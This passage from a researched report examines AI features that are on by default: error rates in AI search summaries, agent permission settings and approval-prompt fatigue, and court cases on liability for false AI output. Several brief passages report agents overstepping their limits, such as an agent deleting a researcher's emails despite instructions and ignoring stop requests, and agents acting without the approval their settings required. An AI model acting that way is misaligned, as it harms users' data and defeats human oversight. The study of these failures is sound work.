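However, a change of opinion may be reasonable. The issues were open to debate, and someone who reads about a real benefit should perhaps become more favourable. The comparison pages also lacked the summary's text, so the experiment can't show whether the same paragraph from a human writer would have persuaded people equally.

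### How often are the summaries wrong?

The best recent measurement compares the summaries with their own sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a language model to split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 factual claims, then to check each claim against the full text of the cited pages:

- 89.0% had support, although for 4.4% it was only loose.
- 7.0% did not appear in the cited pages.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page.
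- 1.4% concerned a point on which the cited pages disagreed with one another.

One summary stated that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, while the source said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The researchers found that 11% of claims lacked proper support, but those claims weren't necessarily false. Some of the missing support may have been in social media sources, which the researchers left out. A claim can also match its source and still be false because the source is wrong.

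A typical summary makes about 13 claims, so a low error rate per claim can still affect many summaries. The researchers found 2,609 contradicted claims, which would have affected 35% of summaries if each had been in a different one. The true share is lower, because some summaries must have contained several. Many of these errors would also be in details the reader didn't need.

Google has said that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate" the way other AI systems might. This may be partly true, since a rate of 2.7% is low compared with what earlier audits found for some other AI search tools. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also found that the websites cited in the summaries were, on average, more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. But claims that cited better sources were not noticeably more faithful to what those sources said.

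Averages over trending searches, half of them about sport, may also be a poor guide to the subjects where errors do most harm. An audit by Hu and colleagues, which Chapekis and colleagues cite, found that summaries about pregnancy and baby care gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, describes a different kind of failure. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers, according to Bonk's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026).

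### From fewer clicks to more mistakes?

People click less when they see an AI summary, the summaries contain errors, and a person who doesn't open the source can't discover that the summary misreported it. This makes it plausible that AI Overviews lead people to believe more false things, but these findings don't establish it.

Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking, because people often click to find an answer when there is no summary. Someone who opens one page, reads the answer and leaves hasn't checked it either. The experiment shows that people visited fewer sources, and they probably rarely compared the summary with the pages it cited, but it doesn't show that they used to check answers carefully and stopped.

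Nor does less checking necessarily lead to more errors. The number of people who end up believing something false depends on how often the answer they see is wrong and how often they accept a wrong answer:

false beliefs per 1,000 searches = 1,000 × *e* × *r*

where *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *r* is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Suppose each reader needs one claim from the summary, and treat the 2.7% of claims that contradict a source as the error rate. If readers accept wrong answers as often as people did with automatic display in the meal-planning experiment (64%), about 17 in 1,000 will come away with a false belief. If they are as sceptical as people were when matching faces (28%), it will be about 8.

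The same calculation applies to searching without a summary. If the pages people would otherwise have opened are wrong 5% of the time and people accept half of those errors, they form 25 false beliefs per 1,000 searches, and the summaries are an improvement. With a 1% error rate, they form only 5, and the summaries make things worse. The click data don't show which case is closer to the truth because they don't measure how often those pages are wrong or how often people accept errors from the pages or the summaries.

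Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered a plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, to measure clicks, scrolling, time and satisfaction. They did not plan to test what people learned.

### Has anyone measured acceptance of wrong summaries?

Some experiments come close to testing this. Spatharioti and colleagues had people research cars with either an ordinary search engine or one built on a language model, which sometimes gave wrong information. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people using the AI version tended to accept the first answer they got, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kim and colleagues gave people wrong answers to medical questions through an AI search engine and varied how uncertain the wording sounded. People with access to AI in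 that experiment checked facts less and did worse.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with an AI assistant's help. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced the assistant with one that gave wrong answers. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20%, but confidence hardly changed.

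These results make it plausible that many people would accept a wrong AI Overview, but the participants used tools made for the task. On a Google page, the summary appears above links that may disagree with it. Marcoccia and colleagues, whose participants accepted many wrong answers about films, suggest that a single confident answer may be riskier than a search because a search can turn up conflicting sources. A page with an AI Overview can show both a confident answer and conflicting sources, and it isn't clear which would have more influence on what people believe.

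No published experiment appears to have put wrong summaries above ordinary results, varied whether and where they appeared, and counted how many people accepted them. The tools for one already exist. Agarwal and Sen's extension can alter a live results page, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery have released their data, which include thousands of claims that contradict their sources. Researchers could pick questions whose answers they can establish independently, use a mixture of accurate and inaccurate summaries, and randomly assign people to one of four pages:

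- The summary is at the top.
- The same summary is below the third result.
- A button offers the summary, and nothing appears unless the user presses it.
- There is no summary.

Participants would search, answer each question and state how confident they were. Their answers on the page without a summary would show how many people get the question wrong anyway, and those on pages with accurate summaries would show how many people each design keeps from finding the right answer.

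The page with the button would test an idea Agarwal raised with Seufert, which is to tell people that a summary is available and let them decide whether to see it. Agarwal doubted that Google would do this without regulation. The change might make less difference than Agarwal hopes, because people in the film experiment often pressed the button, but people who can see ten links may feel less need to press it.

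Researchers would have to use questions on which a false belief does little harm, and explain the errors afterwards. People may be more careful about a drug dose than about the route of a spacecraft, so results from harmless questions could overestimate how often people accept false answers on the subjects that matter most.

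## What changes when an AI feature can act and not only answer?

An AI agent uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a file manager to carry out a task. It can therefore act on its own mistakes before the user can check them.

Suppose a user asks Gemini, the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser, to book a table for four on Friday. Its auto browse function shows a plan, and once the user clicks "Start Task", Gemini can open restaurant websites, including any the user has signed in to, and fill in the user's details. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends a message, submits a form or schedules an event. It may hand the task back to the user for steps such as paying or accepting terms of service.

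A company that ships an agent therefore decides both whether it is on by default and which actions it may take by default without asking. An agent that is off by default could still be allowed to do anything in a person's email without asking once they turn it on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much an agent does alone, whatever it is capable of. For example, software that can fill in a booking form can usually submit it too, so its developers decide whether it asks first.

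The common permission settings are:

- Ask every time: the user approves each action.
- Ask for risky actions: routine actions go ahead, and the software stops at the others.
- Never ask: the agent carries on until it finishes or the user interrupts it.

Some products also let users write standing rules, such as never opening a certain folder. A rule only helps if the software enforces it, because an agent may not follow an instruction typed into the chat. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and didn't stop when told to.

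### What current products start with

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced that Copilot Actions, an agent that works with a person's apps and files, would be off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that only an administrator can turn on the setting it depends on, which then applies to everyone who uses that computer. In a shared household, one person's choice can therefore set the default for everyone else.

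At first, turning on the setting also let agents read and change files in six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. By December 2025, Microsoft had changed newer test versions of Windows to require separate consent before an agent could access those folders. Users could choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent.

Chrome users can turn off auto browse with a switch called "Let Gemini browse for you". If they leave it on, Gemini doesn't act until they request a task and approve the plan. But Google warns that Gemini might buy something without permission, and tells users that they are responsible for what it does during a task.

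For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, in May and June 2026. They found large differences in how agents handled permissions, even within one product. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed a permission, and they found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no such permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

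A setting's label could also mislead users. With "Needs approval" selected, the Claude chatbot sometimes let an automatic reviewer decide, and in one test it created an email draft without asking the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

| Product | Starting arrangement |
|---|---|
| Windows agent features (preview, December 2025) | Off; once on, Windows asks before an agent opens personal folders |
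| Gemini in Chrome | The user approves a plan, and Gemini aims to ask again before sensitive steps |
| ChatGPT, chat mode (mid-2026) | Asks before every action that needs a permission |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (mid-2026) | No permission settings for the remote browser |
| Claude Code, until August 2026 | Asks before every file change and command |
| Claude Code, since August 2026 on most individual and team plans | An automated check lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones |

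Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is the best-documented case because Anthropic has published data from before it changed the default. *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the original default "purposefully conservative". That default also prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so these users had chosen to change the default.

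Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

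People who watch an agent work can still miss what matters. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but missed the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, had reported 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode with no prompts. About half of command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command.

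A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, someone who reads them all and refuses only that one will approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do refuse some requests for approval. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject a harmless one because they prefer a different approach.

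Other evidence does suggest that prompts wear people down. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often prompts prevent harm.

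### Can people catch a dangerous request?

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

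According to the published figures, the testers would also have added little to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A prompt that people approve by reflex adds little protection and may make a product look safer than it is.

However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than someone whose files are at risk. The result is better evidence of how people click through a long series of prompts than of how an engineer carefully reviews one important change. The automated check did worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, missing 17%. In the post reporting that test, Anthropic acknowledged that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

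Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under automatic review. But users chose their own setting and may have used the two settings for different work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which support its own product decision. An agent that stops less often can do more work, and the company says business customers who adopted automatic review completed about 25% more code changes. In its February report, it also argued against rules requiring people to approve every action. Even so, its figures are the most detailed available.

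On 14 August 2026, automatic review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw an invitation to switch, so the change mostly affected people who were still approving actions one by one rather than those who had turned approval prompts off. It probably protects people who approved actions without reading them, but it removes a check from those who read carefully unless they notice and change the setting back.

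In late October, Anthropic began making automatic review the default in most Claude apps. The published data cover only Claude Code, and people who use an agent to manage email or travel may respond to prompts differently from programmers.

### Asking less often

Yan's experiment is closer to this everyday use. In it, 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

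One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and opening private data.

| | Ask every time | Ask about flagged actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
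| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Asking only about flagged actions cut the number of prompts by nearly half, which saved time. It also blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions, but the gap of six percentage points could be due to chance in an experiment of this size. The experiment therefore shows no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

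The filter had flagged all seven unrequested actions, so a person approved every one that went ahead. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. When the agent asked about every action, 88% of people allowed that call, but about a third also let it read their private messages.

Of the three arrangements, the rules people wrote for themselves gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was already working. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about, and Yan cannot say why they approved so many. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, but the result was similar among the original participants. People felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

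### Asking better questions

A company could also improve the approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a single line of computer code, which gives people less information than a preview of the change would.

Even a clear description of one action may not be enough for a user to decide whether to approve it. For example, a user may be happy for an agent to open the payroll file and to email a colleague, but not to email the payroll file to that colleague. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that explains what the next action would lead to, given what the agent has already done. People using it decided faster than people who saw the same evidence as a log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the experiment was too small to be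 confident about that difference.

The timing of these checks matters too. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of a 30-step task, a check at step 10 leaves six steps to redo, while a check only at the end leaves 26. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used this trade-off between checking and redoing work to choose when an agent should pause. In an experiment with 48 people, pausing at these points cut task time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. The experiment did not measure whether the pauses prevented harmful approvals.

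Redoing a task only helps if the user can undo the mistake. Yan therefore suggests giving people a few seconds to cancel reversible actions instead of asking about each one, although the experiment did not test this. For instance, an agent could save an email as a draft without asking and ask only before sending it.

An agent that asks the user only before irreversible actions might need very few prompts. In its February report, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers were irreversible. But Claude made that estimate from limited context, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. An agent that sends messages and buys things would have to ask more often.

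## Who is answerable for a wrong output that nobody asked for?

Google tells people who use auto browse in Chrome that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task. Those users have at least requested the task and approved a plan. It is harder to assign responsibility to someone who believes a wrong summary they didn't request, and harder still to assign it to a person the summary defames, who may never have used the product.

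### The same error, reached two ways

Since Aristotle, philosophers writing about responsibility have asked what a person knew and could control. Lawyers assessing a company also ask what it could foresee. A default can change the answer to each question.

Suppose an email program summarizes a letting agent's message as "Inspection moved to Thursday", when the message said that the inspection could not be moved to Thursday. Dana, the tenant, misses the appointment and has to pay €80 for another. In one version, Dana turned the summaries on a month ago, on a screen that explained they could be wrong. In the other, an overnight update turned them on.

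In both versions, Dana could open the full message with one tap, so she had the same control when she read the summary. But in the opt-in version she knew a machine had written it and had decided the convenience was worth some mistakes. In the default-on version she may have thought the summary was in the agent's own words.

The company's position changes more than Dana's. A company that turns a feature on for everyone can foresee that many people will never notice the setting. It can even estimate how many more of them its mistakes will harm. If *N* is the number of users, *a* and *b* are the shares who have the feature when it starts on and off, and *h* is the chance that someone with the feature suffers harm from a mistake in a given year, then

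extra people harmed per year = *N* × (*a* − *b*) × *h*

With 10 million users, an *a* of 96%, a *b* of 40% and an *h* of 1 in 10,000, the default harms 560 more people a year. The formula assumes that people who have the feature only because it was on by default act on mistakes as often as people who chose it. They may do so less often if they ignore the summaries, or more often if they don't realise that AI wrote them. The company can also fairly count the benefits, since the 5.6 million extra users receive correct summaries too, and some will catch an appointment they would have missed.

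Who is answerable also depends on what the user has learned from using the feature. Someone who has read default-on summaries every morning for a year, and has caught a few errors, knows roughly what Dana knew after opting in. So the default should matter most in the first weeks, and for features that people rarely see.

Whether a feature is on by default matters differently to third parties than to users. If an AI summary wrongly calls a business a fraud, the business consented to nothing, whether the feature was on by default or the user turned it on. For the business, the default mainly determines how many customers see the claim.

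### "AI can make mistakes"

Companies commonly answer complaints about wrong output by pointing to a notice that AI can make mistakes. This response has some merit because the notice is true, nobody can build a language model that never errs, and the reader often knows better than the company how much depends on an answer. Someone looking up a medicine dose can take the warning seriously, while someone checking a trivia answer can ignore it.

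Google has taken the defence further in court. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued over AI Overviews that described him as a convicted murderer serving a life sentence. In a January 2026 brief, Google argued that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Yet after losing a German case a few months later, the company told the press that the "vast majority" of the summaries were accurate, according to Connor in Deutsche Welle. Both statements could be correct, but readers who believe that the summaries are mostly accurate have little reason to check them.

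Checking every claim in an AI Overview is worth doing for a medicine dose, but not for most searches. About 2.7% of the claims contradict a page they cite, so a reader would have to check about 37 claims to find one contradiction, which would take 25 minutes at 40 seconds per check. A general notice can't help people decide which claims to check, because it is the same above a correct claim and a false one.

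A regional court in Munich made a related point in the case Google lost, observing that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link (LG München I, 2026). The court also thought that Google could do some checking itself by comparing each summary with the pages behind it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit of AI Overviews shows that this is feasible on a large scale. A company could use such a check to mark doubtful sentences, and well-timed warnings gave people some protection in the chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

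A notice that AI makes mistakes protects third parties even less. If an AI output wrongly states that a builder is being sued for deceptive sales, a customer may know that AI makes mistakes and still hire someone else to be safe.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, while the system and its makers keep their reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

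One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Much of the later discussion centred on pilot error. Elish objects that the blame was not divided among engineers, managers and pilots in proportion to their control of the flight, but doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes.

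A default-on summary can put its reader in a similar position. The company chooses the model, the wording, where the summary appears on the screen and whether it starts on or off. The reader is the last person who could catch the error, and the company asks them to do so in the notice.

There is a good case for leaving users some of the responsibility. Unlike a pilot in a storm, someone reading an AI Overview doesn't have to act within seconds, and the sources are on the same page. People already accept that they should double-check a newspaper's tip or a stranger's directions when it matters. Relieving users of all responsibility might also make them more careless.

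The reply works best when the original is short and visible, like Dana's email. It is weaker for a summary of a 40-page contract, where checking means doing the work the summary was supposed to save, and for a lock screen that people glance at while walking. Even readers who can check may have no reason to. In the Pew data, people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits, so a company that relies on readers to catch mistakes can foresee that most won't try.

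Dana's carelessness and the company's decision can both have contributed to the missed appointment. In such cases, many legal systems reduce the injured person's compensation according to their share of the fault, rather than making one party bear the whole loss. That seems the better model here. A user who ignored an obvious warning about a high-stakes answer should recover less, but the default is still relevant.

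It is unknown whether ordinary people see it this way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When both had erred, people blamed the human more, as Elish's idea would predict. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether people blame a user less when the AI output was unrequested. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving two groups Dana's story, changing only whether Dana or an update had turned the summaries on, and asking how much of the €80 each party should pay. A third version, in which Dana had used the default-on summaries for a year, would show whether people excuse her less after long use.

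### What courts have decided

An early case involved output that the user had requested. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, but linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

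Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, but the tribunal found that he had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a company failing to make its customer responsible for checking a chatbot's answer.

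OpenAI had more success with warnings in Georgia, where the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had shown what warnings the journalist saw, and partly because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer was probably false. The journalist had also not believed it. A disclaimer is easier to defend when someone is testing a chatbot they opened themselves, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases where a person glances at a summary they never requested.

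Three American suits against Google are less advanced. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers had told the company they cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. There had been no such lawsuit. Google moved the case to federal court. Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back, and that request was still pending when the law firm Haynes Boone wrote *Defamation in the AI Age*. No ruling on liability has been reported.

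In Keene's case, a federal judge in Illinois let part of the claim proceed in September 2026 and treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. On 14 October, Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that AI Overviews still contained false claims about him in late September, well over a year after he first complained (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026).

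The activist Robby Starbuck is suing over answers from Google's chatbots, including false accusations of sexual assault. In July, a Delaware judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case. Adams (2026) explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the court could not yet tell how prominent the disclaimer was, how it was worded, or whether people researching Starbuck had seen it. The decision means only that the claim is possible, because at this stage the judge had to assume Starbuck's allegations were true.

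In these American suits, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody at Google reads a summary before it appears, so Keene and Starbuck both rely on having told Google about the problem. A suit by a well-known person over an error that nobody has reported is therefore hard to win, whether or not the feature was on by default.

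German courts have gone further. The Munich case, decided on 28 May 2026, concerned two publishing companies and their online shop. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". If the user accepted the suggestion, an AI Overview confirmed the accusation, then described subscription traps and advised readers what to do. A user could therefore see the accusation without asking for a summary or typing the word "scam".

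None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms the summary named, so the court, LG München I, treated the summary as Google's own statement rather than a list of what others had written. Otherwise, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claim. The publishers had complained to Google on 2 February, and a similar text was still appearing eight days later. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

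Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is an interim order to stop, which requires no proof of fault under German law, and it awards no compensation. The judges did not decide whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. Google has said it will appeal.

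Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case. A perfume seller objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) found that Google was not using the trademarks itself, because an attentive user would see the answers as a new format for search results. *KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the two rulings are compatible because the Berlin answers largely kept to what the linked pages contained, while the Munich summary added accusations that were not in its linked pages.

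| Case | How the AI output reached people | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A customer asked a chatbot | Customer won, February 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A journalist asked ChatGPT | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | Customers searched Google | No ruling on liability |
| Keene v. Google | AI Overview | Part of the claim proceeding; complaint amended October 2026 |
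| Starbuck v. Google | Users asked chatbots | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |
| Frankfurt, surgeons v. Google | AI Overview | Google won on the facts, September 2025 |
| Munich, publishers v. Google | AI Overview | Interim order against Google, May 2026; Google plans to appeal |
| Berlin, perfume seller v. Google | AI Overview and AI Mode | Google won, June 2026 |
| Aachen, doctor v. Google | AI Mode | Interim order against Google, autumn 2026 |

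As far as reports show, none of these courts decided a case on the ground that the user had not asked for AI output. The Munich judges came closest. They stressed that Google had introduced the feature itself and that people could search without it, so Google could not claim the protection that German law gives search engines as a necessary part of the internet. They added that readers had no particular reason to verify a summary that seemed complete. Both points fit an argument about defaults, but the reasoning that the internet can do without the feature would also apply to a chatbot that people open themselves.

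The Berlin court described AI Overviews as placed ahead of the search results and AI Mode as activated by the user, but it treated them alike. It even counted the AI Overview's position in Google's favour, because the position suggested that users would recognise the overview as a summary of the results below.

The Aachen case suggests that a company can also be answerable for output the user asked for. AI Mode had attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a doctor, who complained to Google the day he found out. Google declined to act, and the court barred the false answers (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). This makes sense because defamation law protects the person described, and the text is just as false if a reader requested it. Whether the output was requested should matter more when the injured person is the user.

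### Could a default be a product defect?

An injured user might sue over the product's design. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of negligence. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and software that people use online.

A product is defective under the directive if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its design, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. A default could be relevant to each of these. It is part of the design, and it makes some uses foreseeable that would otherwise be rare, such as a hurried patient reading a dosage summary without knowing that AI wrote it. The directive's preamble also indicates that a warning cannot make an otherwise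 defective product safe, which weakens the defence that users were told AI can make mistakes. The user's own fault can still reduce the compensation.

But the directive would not cover most of the errors in this section. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, so it excludes damage to reputation, and Dana could not use it to recover her €80.

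The directive also does not count information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Google could argue that an AI Overview with a wrong dose is like the column. A claimant could answer that the defect is in the software, which generates medical advice and shows it to everyone without being asked. No court has yet ruled on that argument under the new directive.

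American judges have made a similar distinction. After a 14-year-old boy who had used Character.AI's chatbots died by suicide, his mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

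Defaults came up more directly in litigation over teenagers' use of social media. Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for publishing what other people post. In November 2023, a federal judge in California held that the law blocked the claim that platforms should limit session length by default, but not the claim that they should offer users tools to limit their own time. A default was therefore harder to challenge than a missing option. Section 230 may be less of an obstacle to claims over AI output, because the company's own software writes that output. Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's case didn't rely on Section 230.

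Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For most products, the claimant needs an engineer to describe one, but for a feature that is on by default, the alternative is the same software with the feature off by default. Microsoft's change to Recall shows that a company can make that change within weeks. It is harder to judge whether the feature would still be useful enough if fewer people had it.

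The claimant would also have to show that the default caused the harm. In the example with 10 million users, 96 in 100 have the feature, and 56 of those 96 (58%) have it only because it started on. A randomly chosen person with the feature is therefore more likely than not to have avoided it under opt-in. If 60 in 100 users would have turned it on themselves, that share falls to 38%. Courts usually want evidence about the particular claimant, but they could start with these shares, which often only the company could supply. The directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses.

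Turning a feature on by default is unlikely to count as a defect by itself if the feature is otherwise safe. The default could be the deciding factor if the feature makes dangerous errors and the company knew that many people would see them without having chosen to use the feature.

### When the default is at work

In a workplace, at least three parties may have had a chance to prevent the same error. Suppose a software vendor adds AI summaries to its word processor and turns them on by default. The administrator at a chain of dental clinics leaves them on. An office manager opens the lease for an X-ray machine, reads in the summary that cancelling requires 30 days' notice, and gives 30 days' notice. The lease requires 90 days, so the clinic owes another two months' rent.

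- The vendor could have shipped the summaries off, or displayed the relevant clause beside each one. It knew roughly how often they were wrong, but not that anyone would use one to cancel a lease.
- The administrator could have tested the feature on a few contracts, warned the staff or turned it off. But the administrator may not have known about it. REI had its own marketing staff and still missed a default in its advertising account.
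- The office manager could have found the clause in a minute and was the only one who knew that money depended on it. But she may not have known that AI wrote the summary.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If the office manager knew she was reading an AI summary, that was probably her. If the summaries arrived in an unannounced update, she lacked the information she needed, and the vendor could have given it to every customer at once with a clear label. Switching a feature on without telling users can therefore shift responsibility from them back to the vendor.

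The law won't necessarily follow that reasoning. The leasing company can hold the clinic to its contract no matter who misread it, just as Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot said. The clinic could try to recover the money from the vendor, but business software contracts often limit such claims. The Product Liability Directive would not help, since it compensates only natural persons and does not cover purely financial loss. If the clinic can't recover the money, it bears the loss, and the office manager may be blamed, which is the pattern Elish described.

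Some professionals have a duty to check their work, and a default setting is unlikely to remove that duty. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research, and the other signed the filing without checking the cases or knowing that his colleague had used it. A lawyer who signs a filing has to check it wherever the text came from, so the duty would probably also cover an invented case in a summary that the word processor had added unasked. An office manager has made no such professional commitment. Before disciplining her, the clinic should at least establish that she knew the feature was on and had time to check its output.

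If the feature were off by default, the administrator's role would be clearer. Someone at the clinic would have to turn it on, and could later be asked what they had tested and what they had told the staff. When a feature is on by default, there may be nobody at the clinic who decided to use it or can explain why it is on.

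## What does the EU's Digital Services Act require of AI features placed by default?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms and search engines, does not ban AI features that are on by default, but it limits how companies can introduce them. It requires the largest services to look for risks in their own design and reduce them, even if nobody has complained, whereas courts usually deal with a wrong output after it has harmed someone. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, also advised platforms not to switch on AI features for children.

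### Which AI features does the act cover?

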